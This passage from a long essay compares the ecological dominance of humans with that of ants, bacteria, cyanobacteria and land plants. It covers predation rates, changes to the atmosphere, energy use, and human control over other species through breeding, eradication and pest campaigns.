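HANPP covers only plants on land, so it leaves out fishing and most of the effects of hunting. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont et al., 2015) compared the share of adult animals that humans and other predators kill each year, using 2,125 estimates from around the world. Fisheries took adult fish at a median rate 14 times that of other marine predators. On land, hunters killed large carnivores, such as wolves and bears, at about nine times the rate that these carnivores kill one another, but hunters and wild predators killed herbivores at similar rates.

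Wild predators often take young animals, many of which would die anyway, while human hunters and fishers tend to take the large adults that produce the next generation. The same number of kills by humans therefore does more damage to the population. The comparison covers only populations that humans exploit, so it doesn't give the overall rate at which people kill wild animals.

Many of the animals that humans kill are keystone species. Sea otters eat sea urchins, and where hunters had wiped out the otters for their fur, urchins stripped whole kelp forests. Boris Worm and Robert Paine proposed in 2016 that humans are a "hyperkeystone" species, which Quanta Magazine describes as one that has profound effects by exploiting other keystones. CI leaves out this kind of indirect effect, in which a hunter who kills a few thousand otters can change a coast without taking any kelp.

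Humans can also turn other species into keystones. After people settled Mangaia in the Cook Islands, all the birds that ate fruit or nectar disappeared. Power and colleagues report that a single species of flying fox, a large bat, is now the only flying vertebrate there that can carry large seeds. Researchers searching for seeds spread by vertebrates found none on Guam, where hunters have nearly eliminated the flying foxes as well, but many on Samoa, which still has plenty of bats.

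Such cases do not show that a large effect requires intelligence, because sea stars have no brain. Power and colleagues also suggest that newly arrived species may affect a community unusually strongly because the residents have not evolved alongside them, and they cite the damage done by many invasive species. Humans were newcomers nearly everywhere outside Africa, so some of their effect may be due to their being new.

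### What ants do

Ants affect ecosystems mainly by moving things. Leafcutter ants can remove tens of tonnes of soil for a single large nest, and Power and colleagues note that the tunnels carry water through hillsides. Ants also spread the seeds of more than 11,000 plant species. Many of these seeds have a fatty attachment that ants eat. The ants carry the seed to the nest, remove the attachment and discard the rest, often where the seed can germinate out of reach of rodents and fire.

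A single ant species can be a keystone species. Power and colleagues give the example of *Anoplolepis custodiens*, which buries the seeds of shrubs in the protea family in South Africa. It has this role in only one type of shrubland, because other animals spread the seeds elsewhere. In parts of the same region, invasive Argentine ants drove out the native seed carriers. Ants were still plentiful there, but far fewer seedlings came up because the Argentine ants ate the attachments on the seeds and left the seeds on the surface.

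Ants as a group have more widespread effects than any one species. Nobody has a global figure for those effects comparable to HANPP, so we can't rank ants against humans by total effect. But their effects are quite different in kind, since humans mostly reduce what is available to other species, while many plants and animals rely on what ants do.

### If humans, ants or bacteria disappeared

The removal experiment suggests a simple way to test a group's dominance, by asking what would happen to the rest of life if the group vanished. Nobody can run this test on a global scale, but we can work out some of the consequences.

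If humans disappeared, other species would gain the 10,342 million tonnes of plant matter that humans now harvest. Total plant growth on land would rise by only about 2% once natural vegetation had returned. In Asia it would fall, because fields there now produce more plant matter than the vegetation they replaced. Most crops and many breeds of livestock would die out, as would the human head louse, which lives only on humans. Most wild species would probably do better, though forests would need decades or centuries to recover and extinct species would not return.

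The loss of ants would do more harm. Some plants would lose their only effective means of spreading seeds, and specialised predators such as anteaters would lose much of their food. Termites and earthworms would still turn the soil, but other animals may not replace everything ants do. In a rainforest in Borneo, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) suppressed ants with poisoned bait and found that the removal of food left on the forest floor fell by about half, and that other animals did not make up the difference.

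Without bacteria, most of the life we can see would eventually die. Only bacteria and some archaea can turn nitrogen from the air into a form that living things can use, and plants cannot grow without it. Cattle and other ruminants depend on microbes to digest grass. *Life in a World without Microbes* (Gilbert and Neufeld, 2014) predicts that if all bacteria and archaea disappeared, human society would collapse within about a year as the food supply failed, and most plants and animals would die out more slowly.

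So bacteria are indispensable and humans are not, partly because the comparison sets one species against a vast group. A single species of bacteria may be easy to replace. Quanta Magazine describes a model that Yang-Yu Liu and colleagues trained on data from gut, mouth, soil and coral microbes to predict what would happen if each species disappeared. The most important species scored only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu's explanation is that several species often do the same job, so others can take over when one is lost.

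The community importance formula gives the opposite ranking. Bacteria make up 5% to 15% of living matter. Even if every other organism died without them, the part in square brackets could not exceed 1, so their CI would be at most about 19, far smaller in magnitude than the −1,800 for humans. CI is large in magnitude when a small mass has a large effect, whether positive or negative, but when we use the removal test to decide what is indispensable, we count only the help that others cannot do without.

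A species can have great power over others without helping them, so how much other species need it is a poor measure of its power. Chimpanzees spread the seeds of many forest trees by eating their fruit, and some of those trees might decline without them. If dominance meant being needed by wild species, chimpanzees could well outrank humans, and premise 2 would be false.

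## Dominance as change to the planet

An organism can also affect species it never meets by altering the air, water, rocks or climate. This can be considered dominance because such changes set the conditions for all other life and can outlast the organism that caused them. The review *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* (Algeo and Shen, 2023) puts cyanobacteria, land plants and technological humans in the same class of extinction triggers, alongside meteorites and volcanic eruptions.

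### Cyanobacteria and the rise of oxygen

Cyanobacteria are bacteria that live by photosynthesis. They get hydrogen by splitting water and release oxygen as waste. Some other photosynthetic bacteria get their hydrogen from substances such as hydrogen sulphide, which are far less plentiful than water. Watson (2025) notes in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that photosynthesis that splits water evolved only once. Plants and algae acquired it when their ancestors took in cyanobacteria, or cells that already contained them.

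Rocks contain evidence of brief whiffs of oxygen as early as 2.9 billion years ago, but it did not build up then because it reacted with the young Earth's plentiful methane, dissolved iron and volcanic gas. That supply slowly shrank as hydrogen from methane escaped into space and less reactive material came up from the Earth's interior. Once oxygen passed a few parts per million of the air, its rise became fast and permanent. Watson puts the increase at several orders of magnitude, to about 1% of the atmosphere, compared with 21% today.

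*A 200-million-year delay in permanent atmospheric oxygenation* (Poulton, Bekker and Cumming, 2021) traces the rise in atmospheric oxygen using sulphur, iron and carbon in ancient marine sediments from South Africa. Oxygen first passed about 2 ppm some 2.43 billion years ago, then repeatedly fell below that level and recovered. It has stayed above that level for only about the last 2.22 billion years.

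The oxygen reacted with methane, a strong greenhouse gas, which may be why ice spread close to the Equator in the same period. It also altered the minerals near the Earth's surface and made possible the ozone layer, which blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

Oxygen may have poisoned most of the life then on Earth, as popular accounts often say. Algeo and Shen think a mass extinction likely, because oxygen damages cells that have no protection against it, but they concede that the evidence is scant, since microbes of that age left few fossils. There is better evidence about the survivors. Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025), in *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, used the family trees of bacterial genes to infer which ancestral bacteria could use oxygen. Most of the major groups acquired that ability only after oxygen levels rose. Animals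 came much later, and nearly all need oxygen.

### Land plants

Before plants moved ashore, the land was mostly bare rock with thin crusts of microbes. Plants began to spread over it about 470 million years ago. They created new kinds of soil, changed how land eroded and altered the air.

Land plants removed carbon dioxide from the air in two ways. They sped up the weathering of rock, and they added to the carbon buried in the ground. In weathering, carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater reacts with silicate rock, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where much of the carbon ends up in limestone. Roots and the finer threads of mosses break up the rock and release acids, so more of it reacts. Burial works because a growing plant takes in carbon dioxide and gives off oxygen, and decay normally reverses the exchange. If mud covers a dead plant before it decays, the carbon stays in the ground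 and the oxygen stays in the air. Weathering increases this burial because it releases phosphorus, a nutrient that limits growth on land and at sea.

*Earliest land plants created modern levels of atmospheric oxygen* credits these processes with raising oxygen towards its present level. Fossil charcoal shows that the air contained more than 15–17% oxygen by 420 to 400 million years ago, because fires cannot spread with much less.

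The effect of plants on carbon dioxide is less certain. Many researchers held that the first forests, about 385 million years ago, cut it roughly tenfold. Dahl, Harding and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Low atmospheric CO2 levels before the rise of forested ecosystems*, using 66 fossils of lycophytes, the group that includes today's clubmosses. They estimated carbon dioxide from each plant's carbon isotopes and the density and size of its leaf pores, which vary with the carbon dioxide around it, and calibrated the method on living relatives in a greenhouse. They found only 525 to 715 ppm before forests spread, about twice the pre-industrial level, so the first forests could not have caused a tenfold fall to modern levels. In their model, trees with deep roots made little difference, but earlier plants with shallow roots could have cooled the climate.

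Land plants may have harmed life in the sea. Algeo and Shen link them to two of the five largest extinctions of the past 540 million years, in the Late Ordovician and Late Devonian. On their account, weathering washed nutrients into the sea, algae bloomed, and their decay used up the oxygen in the water. Algeo and Shen prefer this to a volcanic cause because the climate cooled and carbon was buried in both periods. They admit there is no clear evidence that an important new plant group appeared just before either extinction.

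### Human changes to rock, air and nitrogen

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, compared the dry mass of all living things with the mass of the solid objects people have made and still use. Human-made mass was about 3% of living mass in 1900. It then doubled roughly every 20 years and equalled living mass, at about 1,100 billion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. Most human-made mass is concrete, gravel and sand. People were adding 30 billion tonnes a year, which for each person on Earth is more than their body weight every week.

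The crossover date depends on what is counted. Including the water in living things moves it to about 2037. Using dry mass and including demolished buildings and other solid waste moves it to about 2013. The comparison also weighs human structures against the bodies of other organisms, leaving out what those organisms have built. Much of the world's limestone consists of old shells and skeletons, and it far outweighs all cities combined. Limestone is also the main raw material for cement, so some of the material in the human total was originally produced by sea creatures.

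Carbon dioxide in the air has risen by more than half since 1750. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2026) projects an average of 427.7 ppm for 2026, up from about 278 ppm in 1750. In 2025, fossil fuels, cement and land clearance released 42.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which contained 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon. About 4.4 billion tonnes of that carbon stayed in the air. The sea took up another 3.2 billion tonnes, which makes seawater more acidic.

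Factories also turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use, which microbes once did almost alone. Brioche (2026), in *Nitrogen (Fixed)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, estimates that factories worldwide made ammonia containing 160 million tonnes of nitrogen in 2025. *Global terrestrial nitrogen fixation and its modification by agriculture* (2025) estimates natural fixation on land at 65 million tonnes a year. Earlier estimates were higher, partly because researchers had measured in places where nitrogen-fixing organisms were 17 times more common than the world average. Microbes that live with crops such as soybeans, or in sown pasture, fix another 56 million tonnes. Factories therefore fix more nitrogen than all the microbes on land, wild and farmed. It is less clear whether they fix more than nature as a whole, because most estimates for the sea exceed 100 million tonnes.

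### Size, speed and effect per unit of mass

One rough way to compare the groups is by the gases each has added to the air. The figure for land plants is deliberately high because it assumes they produced all of today's oxygen in just 50 million years.

| | Cyanobacteria | Land plants | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas added | Oxygen | Oxygen | Carbon dioxide |
| Amount (ppm) | 10,000 | At most 210,000 | 150 |
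| Period (years) | 200 million | 50 million | 276 |
| Average rate (ppm a year) | 0.00005 | At most 0.004 | 0.5 |

Humans rank last by the size of the change they have made to the planet. Cyanobacteria added at least 60 times as much gas to the air as humans have, and the oxygen made animal life possible. A molecule of carbon dioxide affects the climate far more than a molecule of oxygen, so comparing amounts of gas understates the warming humans have caused. But even a large change in climate is a smaller change than adding oxygen to air that had none.

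Humans are changing the atmosphere much faster than cyanobacteria or land plants did. Carbon dioxide is now rising by about 2.2 ppm a year, some 500 times the highest estimated rate for land plants. The average rate for cyanobacteria doesn't reflect fast periods and reversals, but this hardly affects the ranking. A change of 10,000 ppm would take about 4,500 years at the present human rate, and no geological evidence suggests that oxygen rose that quickly. Faster change gives other species less time to move or adapt.

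Humans also lead on lasting change per unit of biomass. Nobody knows what the ancient cyanobacteria weighed, but to match humans at their average rate, they would have had to weigh less than about 1,400 tonnes of carbon in total, which is implausibly little for organisms that changed the planet's air. The lead is much smaller if we count all the carbon that passes through each group. The cyanobacteria of today's open ocean take in roughly 12 billion tonnes of carbon a year, about 90 times their own mass, and humans release nearly 200 times theirs. The mass of these cyanobacteria is so uncertain that the ranking could be reversed. Humans have a larger lead on lasting change because other organisms soon return almost all of the carbon that cyanobacteria take in, while much of what humans release stays in the air for centuries.

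The human figures per unit of mass also leave out the mass of machines. Engines, furnaces and power stations produce most of the carbon dioxide, and human-made objects outweigh human bodies by more than 8,000 to 1 in dry mass. If we include the machines' mass in the human total, the human lead on this measure largely disappears.

### Power as energy per unit of time

The palaeobiologist Geerat Vermeij proposes power as a single scale for all these organisms in his book *The Evolution of Power* (2023). He uses the word in the physicist's sense, "energy taken up or spent per unit of time", as quoted in UC Davis' *Geerat Vermeij Discusses New Book*. Vermeij argues that natural selection persistently favours more powerful organisms because power gives them an immediate advantage over competitors. He calls humans the most powerful species that has ever lived, "both collectively and individually".

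The collective claim holds up well. People use roughly 600 exajoules (600 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules) of fuel and electricity a year, an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts), and their bodies use about 0.8 terawatts more. Land plants make about 61 billion tonnes of carbon in new growth a year, based on figures from Matej and colleagues. At about 37 million joules per kilogram of carbon, that is about 72 terawatts. Growth in the sea is similar, which brings the world total to around 140 terawatts. Humans therefore use about a quarter as much energy as land plants store in new growth, and about a seventh as much as all plants and algae store, without counting the crops and timber that HANPP measures. Plants as a group store more energy than humans use, but probably no single plant species accounts for a quarter of all growth on land.

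According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), all wild land mammals together use as much power to move about as one large 2-gigawatt (2-billion-watt) power station produces. Human energy use equals the output of nearly 10,000 such stations.

The claim about individuals is weaker. The average person uses about 2,400 watts, including fuel and electricity. A 100-tonne blue whale uses about 19,000 watts at rest, by the usual formula relating body size to metabolism. A pilot flying an airliner controls far more power than a whale does, but few people are doing so at any moment.

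Premise 2 of the chimpanzee-to-human argument is true on this scale. If a chimpanzee uses about 100 watts, 250,000 of them use 25 million watts, and humans use some 800,000 times as much. Population size again accounts for most of the gap, but each human also uses about 24 times as much energy as a chimpanzee. Most of that difference per head comes from fossil fuels, the buried remains of ancient plants and algae, which supply more than four-fifths of the energy people use beyond their food. Vermeij attributes much of human dominance to "ultrasociality", meaning features of human society such as farming and the division of labour. A person can therefore accept his ranking without accepting that individual intelligence explains it.

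### The vote on the Anthropocene

Vermeij cites the Anthropocene, a proposed unit of geological time defined by human influence, as do Elhacham and colleagues. In early 2024, the committee responsible for the most recent part of the geological timescale rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, although Algeo and Shen had expected geologists to ratify it soon. The committee's parent body, the International Union of Geological Sciences, upheld the result despite complaints about the procedure.

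The proposal would have started a new epoch in 1952, marked by plutonium that hydrogen bomb tests left in the mud of Crawford Lake in Canada. Some opponents thought this date far too late, because it left out the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Others objected to making an epoch out of a single human lifetime, when most epochs have lasted millions of years. Philip Gibbard and others preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, a looser term that needs no single starting date. Geologists already use the term for the rise of oxygen, the Great Oxidation Event. The dispute was about how to divide geological time, and opponents of the new epoch generally accepted that humans have transformed the planet.

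### Intended changes and by-products

People made most of their buildings, roads and dams on purpose. Elhacham and colleagues describe human-made mass as rock and minerals that people have turned into "a socially useful form". Farmers also meant to replace forest and grassland with fields. Such changes in land use, together with forestry, have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants since farming began. This loss released carbon into the air as a by-product.

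Fertilizing crops with nitrogen produces both kinds of change. Farmers apply about 115 million tonnes of factory-made nitrogen to their fields each year, according to *Self-fertilizing crops*, a 2025 paper on crops that could supply their own. Harvested crops take up only about 35% of it. The other 75 million tonnes or so escape, causing pollution that farmers don't want. Some runs into rivers and lakes, where it feeds algae, and some enters the air as nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas 265 times as strong as carbon dioxide over a century.

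Global warming is a by-product too, because people burn coal, oil and gas for heat, electricity and transport rather than to warm the planet. The warming was foreseeable, since the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that adding carbon dioxide to the air would raise temperatures. But foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it, and the difference matters if "power" in the argument's conclusion means the ability to get what one wants.

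Most extinctions caused by humans were likewise unintended. Algeo and Shen attribute the earlier ones mainly to hunting and to the loss of predators that competed with hunters for prey. They attribute those of the past 250 years mainly to habitat loss. Hunters wanted meat and settlers wanted land, and neither needed a species to disappear. One exception is the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers accused of killing sheep. The government of Tasmania paid bounties for more than 2,000 of them, and the last known one died in a Hobart zoo in 1936.

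## Dominance as control over other species

To control others is to reliably bring about intended outcomes in their lives, even when they resist. Tasmania's bounties on thylacines are an example of such control.

### What counts as control

Control requires an outcome that somebody aimed at, which rules out by-products such as global warming. The outcome must also be reliable, so a hunter who hits one deer in twenty has little control over deer. And it must hold up against resistance. Attracting sparrows by scattering seed in a garden shows little control over them, because they were looking for food anyway. Resistance need not be deliberate, so a bacterium that survives an antibiotic counts as resisting it.

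Control counts as dominance only if it is also asymmetric, meaning that one side decides the other's fate and the other cannot do the same. A horse can throw its rider, but the rider can sell the horse, castrate it or have a vet put it down.

Humans do not share a single aim, which makes "human control" an awkward phrase. In South Africa, rangers protect the same rhinos that poachers try to shoot. Saying that humans control a species can only mean that some people reliably get the outcome they want for it. Where people with similar means want opposite outcomes, perhaps nobody controls the species.

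Bostrom's example of gorillas shows why the parts of the definition matter. He is right that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, but a species can depend on humans in this way without anyone controlling what happens to it. The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes in central Africa increased from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016 because governments and charities paid for patrols and vets. Most other gorilla populations have shrunk through hunting, disease and forest loss, although many people want to save them.

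### Breeding and eradication

Livestock breeding is the clearest case of human control over other species. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised three strains of chicken on the same feed. Breeders had left two of the strains unselected since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks, the birds weighed on average 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kg, a difference that came from breeding rather than feed. Breeding for fast growth also caused unintended leg and heart problems.

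Eradication is a more drastic form of control. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year. Vaccinating whole populations proved slow, so health workers increasingly searched for each outbreak, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone around them. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The only declared stocks of the virus are now in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

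Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and their wild relatives, is the only other infectious disease that people have eradicated. In the 1890s it killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa. Vets wiped it out with a vaccine that gave lifelong immunity, and international agencies declared it gone in 2011. Biologists dispute whether viruses are alive, but virologists classify them into species, and both viruses resisted control in the sense that they spread wherever people didn't stop them.

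Smallpox and rinderpest had weaknesses that made them easier to eradicate. Neither virus had a wild host that could keep it going indefinitely once people and cattle were immune. Survivors did not carry the infection for life, and for each virus, one vaccine protected against every strain. Smallpox also caused a rash that anyone could recognise, which made the remaining cases easier to find.

### Fear of the human voice

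Many wild animals flee when they see or hear people, so people can influence where those animals go without touching them. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human 'super predator' pervades the South African savanna*, compared animals' fear of people with their fear of lions. They ran an automatic camera and speaker at each of 21 waterholes in private reserves next to Kruger National Park for six weeks of the dry season. An animal that triggered the camera heard ten seconds of lions growling, people talking calmly in local languages, dogs barking, gunshots or birdsong, all at the same volume. The birdsong showed how animals react to a harmless sound.

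The cameras recorded 4,238 separate encounters. Across all species, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the water in about 40% less time. In 18 of the 19 species or species groups, animals ran more often or left sooner when they heard people, though not every difference was statistically significant. Dogs and gunshots frightened the animals no more than lions did.

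Elephants were unusual in that they ran more often when they heard lions than when they heard people, but their running was often a defence. Some bunched together and advanced, and some attacked the loudspeaker. When they heard people, they never responded this way and left the waterhole sooner. Zanette and colleagues suggest that adult elephants can fight off lions but have no effective defence against human hunters.

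Experiments on other continents have mostly given similar results. *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* (McGann, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that native marsupials on a Tasmanian sheep farm fled human voices in 44% of trials and barking dogs in 19%. Fallow deer, which settlers brought to the island, fled people no more than other predators, although the number of trials was small. *Wolves and their prey all fear the human 'super predator'* (Kasper, Say-Sallaz and colleagues, 2025) found that legally protected wolves in a Polish forest ran from human voices 2.4 times as often as from birdsong. They also ran from voices more often than from dogs, but that difference could have been due to chance.

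Liana Zanette and Michael Clinchy worked on all three experiments, so a review by other researchers is a useful check. Dsouza, Shanker and Thaker (2025), in *Are Human Super-Predators Always Super-Scary?*, combined 44 studies of 38 species. Their effect sizes are differences between two averages, divided by the typical spread among animals. Where people hunted or fished, animals spent less time feeding (−1.2) and more time watching for danger (+1.1). Tourists and hikers also made animals more watchful (+0.8), but did not clearly reduce feeding. Animals near roads and settlements were less watchful than elsewhere (−1.3), perhaps because their usual predators avoid such places.

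The review left out immediate flight, which the playback experiments mainly measured, so the findings are compatible. Animals may run from a voice and still get used to people who do them no harm. *Wolves respond differently to human cues as they expand into urban landscapes*, a study of 58 individually recognised wolves, found some sign of this. The wolves reacted fearfully to 81% of human voices and 39% of bird calls, but did so less often the more they heard the recordings.

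Animals' fear of people is evidence of control only if people want its effects. The parks around Kruger depend on money from tourists who hope to see animals, so animals that flee are a nuisance there. But people can also use this fear. McGann and colleagues cite experiments in which recorded voices reduced deer damage to crops and kept rhinos out of areas where poachers were active.

### Where control fails

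People have fought rats for thousands of years with cats, traps and poison. Rats are wary of new food, and they learn to avoid anything that makes them ill soon after they eat it. Warfarin, a poison introduced around 1950, overcame this defense because it takes days to work, so rats did not connect the illness with the bait. By 1958 rats on a Scottish farm had evolved resistance to it. Helicopter crews have since cleared rats from the remote island of South Georgia by dropping poisoned bait, but no large city with an established rat population has eliminated its rats.

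Mosquitoes have recovered from even bigger campaigns. By 1962, health workers using the insecticide DDT had eliminated *Aedes aegypti*, which spreads yellow fever and dengue, from 18 countries in the Americas. Governments then relaxed their control efforts, the mosquitoes evolved resistance, and the species returned to almost all of those countries. Malaria, which other mosquitoes spread, still kills about 600,000 people a year.

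Antibiotics once gave doctors reliable control over many bacterial infections, but resistance is weakening that control. The GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only people who would have lived if the drugs had still worked on their infection. Resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths that year. Direct deaths were slightly higher in 2019, at 1.2 million, and the University of Oxford (2024) links the fall to social distancing and other disease-control measures during the pandemic. The collaborators forecast 1.91 million direct deaths a year by 2050.

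The New World screwworm shows that human control over another species can be ingenious but easily lost. The screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, usually starting from a wound. Because a female mates only once, people can attack the species by breeding huge numbers of flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them from aircraft. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that never hatch.

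The method works better as the population shrinks. Suppose a stable wild population has a million males in each generation, and people release nine million sterile ones. If females mate at random, one mating in ten is fertile, and the next generation has 100,000 wild males. After a second release of the same size, only one mating in 91 is fertile, and the next generation has about 1,100. A third release would probably leave none. Insecticide works less well as the population shrinks, because the last few flies are the hardest to find, whereas sterile males look for the females themselves.

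American officials considered the screwworm fly eradicated from the United States in 1966 (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). The United States and its partners later pushed it south through Mexico and Central America. But control was not secure. The United States recorded 95,000 cases in 1972, when flies were still coming in from Mexico. A new outbreak began in Panama and Costa Rica in 2023 and spread north through every country in Central America. By October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people.

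USDA APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* announced the first case of the current US outbreak, in a three-week-old Texas calf, on 3 June 2026. By mid-November there were 139 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and officials were restricting the movement of pets and livestock in all or part of 31 Texas counties, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). Charles's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (2026) reported more than 100 cases in November alone, over half of the total. A plant due to open in Texas in April 2027 will be able to supply 300 million sterile flies a week. The fly did not spread by outsmarting people. Its biological weakness remains, but exploiting it takes continuous work by many governments.

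The "Emu War" of 1932 was a less serious failure than its reputation suggests. About 20,000 emus had moved into the wheat fields of the Campion district in Western Australia, and the army sent only three men, a major and two soldiers, with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The birds scattered into small groups when the soldiers opened fire. The major claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, but emus remained on the farms. In 1934 the government paid bounties on more than 57,000 emus in six months, and farmers later relied on fences. Settlers had exterminated the smaller emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island in the 19th century.

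### Why small, fast-breeding organisms resist best

A population that loses nine-tenths of its members has to double about 3.3 times to recover. In good conditions, *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, so it needs just over an hour. Brown rats can double in about 47 days and need five months. African elephants, which increase by 7% a year at best, need about 34 years. People who want to suppress bacteria or rats have to keep killing them at a rate that would soon drive any large mammal extinct.

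Large numbers and short generations also speed up evolution. If one bacterium in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug, an infection of ten billion bacteria contains about 100 resistant cells before treatment starts. The drug kills the other bacteria, and descendants of the resistant cells can replace them within days. Elephants can evolve under pressure too. During Mozambique's civil war, when soldiers killed elephants for ivory, the share of females born without tusks in Gorongosa National Park rose from about 19% to 51%. But the population fell by more than 90% in the same period, and a few more years of killing could have wiped it out.

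Large numbers do little to protect a species that breeds slowly. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, but each pair usually raised only one chick at a time. Hunters could find the birds easily because they nested in enormous colonies. The last one died in a zoo in 1914.

Cleverness contributes much less to resistance. It helps rats avoid poison, but mosquitoes and bacteria resist at least as well without it. The cleverest wild animals, including apes, elephants and whales, are mostly large and slow to breed, so they are among the easiest for people to wipe out. People can also exploit an animal's ability to learn, since a recording of human speech will drive away a rhino but not a mosquito. A reply to the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes a related point using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each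 other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who thinks rationally about the danger will lose to one they know cannot swerve.

### Control without a mind

Some animals with tiny brains have controlled other species for far longer than humans have. Ants began farming fungi about 66 million years ago, around the time of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Ted Schultz and colleagues reached this date in 2024 by comparing the DNA of 475 kinds of fungus and 276 kinds of ant. They suggest the impact helped by darkening the sky, which killed plants and left plenty of dead matter for fungi to grow on. About 27 million years ago, some ants began to grow fungi that could no longer live in the wild.

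Leafcutter ants carry pieces of leaf into underground chambers, chew them and feed them to a fungus that they eat. They weed out moulds, and many carry bacteria on their bodies that produce antibiotics against one of the most harmful. A young queen takes a pellet of the fungus in her mouth when she leaves to found a colony.

Other ants keep aphids for honeydew, the sugary liquid that aphids excrete. The ants drive off ladybirds and carry their aphids to fresh plants. Some store aphid eggs in the nest over winter, and some eat a portion of their aphids. *Polyergus* ants go further and control other ants. They raid the nests of related species and carry off the pupae. The workers that emerge accept the raiders' nest as their own and do its foraging and nursing. The raiders depend on these workers because their own sickle-shaped jaws, which are good for fighting, are useless for feeding.

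A fungus can control an ant without having a brain. When *Ophiocordyceps* infects a carpenter ant in a tropical forest, the ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant and clamps its jaws on a leaf or twig. In one Thai forest, ants typically bit the underside of leaves about 25 cm above the ground, where the temperature and humidity suited the fungus. The ant dies there, and a stalk grows out of its head and drops spores on the forest floor. Researchers who examined infected ants under the microscope found fungal cells all around the muscles but none in the brain, so the fungus may act partly on the muscles and partly through chemicals that reach the brain. A 48-million-year-old fossil leaf from Germany has similar bite marks.

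Whether these are cases of control depends on what we mean by an aim. Fungi have no minds, and ants presumably don't foresee next season's harvest. But natural selection has shaped their behaviour to produce a particular result, much as an engineer sets a thermostat to keep a room at 20°C. If an aim in this sense is enough, the fungus controls the ant, and control does not need cognition. If an aim has to be in a mind, control needs cognition by definition, so we learn nothing about the world by observing that species with control have minds.

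### Did wheat domesticate people?

If natural selection can supply an aim, crops may have aims too. The journalist Michael Pollan argued in *The Botany of Desire* (2001) that gardeners resemble bees, which collect nectar for themselves and spread a flower's pollen without meaning to. He suggested that grasses similarly used people to defeat the trees, by getting them to clear forests for farmland. The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized the argument in *Sapiens*, claiming that wheat domesticated humans. Wheat was a wild grass of the Middle East ten thousand years ago and now covers more than two million square kilometres. Early farmers cleared stones, carried water and pulled weeds for it, and often ate worse than foragers did.

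Supporters of this view are right that domestication can help a species spread. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, while the last aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627. But Harari points out that farm animals are among the most successful animals in evolutionary terms and among the most miserable as individuals. Domestication spreads their genes, but a calf that spends its short life in a pen doesn't benefit from having many relatives.

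The main reply is that reproductive success is not control. We can tell which species is in control by looking at cases where their interests conflict. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. People then replaced them with tractors and cars, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. The horses could do nothing to keep up demand. When foot-and-mouth disease reached Britain in 2001, the government had more than six million farm animals killed, most of them healthy. Farmers who expect a higher price for maize can likewise plough up their wheat and plant maize.

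Harari has a stronger case about early farmers as a group. Once farming had fed a larger population, there were too many people to go back to foraging, however hard the work was. Humans still depend on grasses, since wheat, rice and maize supply more than 40% of their calories. But depending on these plants does not mean being controlled by them, and human population growth, rather than the plants, prevented a return to foraging.

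The same test gives a mixed result for the leafcutter ants. In laboratory experiments, ants at first collected leaves treated with a chemical that harmed their fungus but not them. Within a day or so they stopped, apparently because they had detected damage to the fungus. The ants and the fungus cannot live without each other, and each affects what the other does, so their relation is not one-sided like that of a farmer and a cow. An infected carpenter ant is worse off than any farmer of wheat, because the fungus that infects it spreads by killing it, and the ant cannot escape once the infection has taken hold.

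### What is distinctive about human control

Each ant lineage controls other species in only a few ways. Leafcutters cannot start keeping cattle or breed a fungus for a new purpose within a few seasons. A strain of the parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is also limited, usually manipulating only one or a few species of ant. Humans control grasses, cattle, flies and viruses by quite different methods, and can change their goals. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed foxes from fur farms for tameness. Within ten generations, nearly a fifth of the cubs sought out people and licked their hands like dogs.

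People also plan far ahead. The smallpox campaign took two decades and relied on workers in dozens of countries who followed a common strategy and revised it when it failed. Human control can also reach species that people have never met. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators had approved vaccines against it by December. The vaccines prevented millions of deaths, though the virus still circulates. Ants can sometimes deal with unfamiliar species too. Argentine ants in California tend aphids that their ancestors never encountered, but they use the same behavior they already used with aphids at home.

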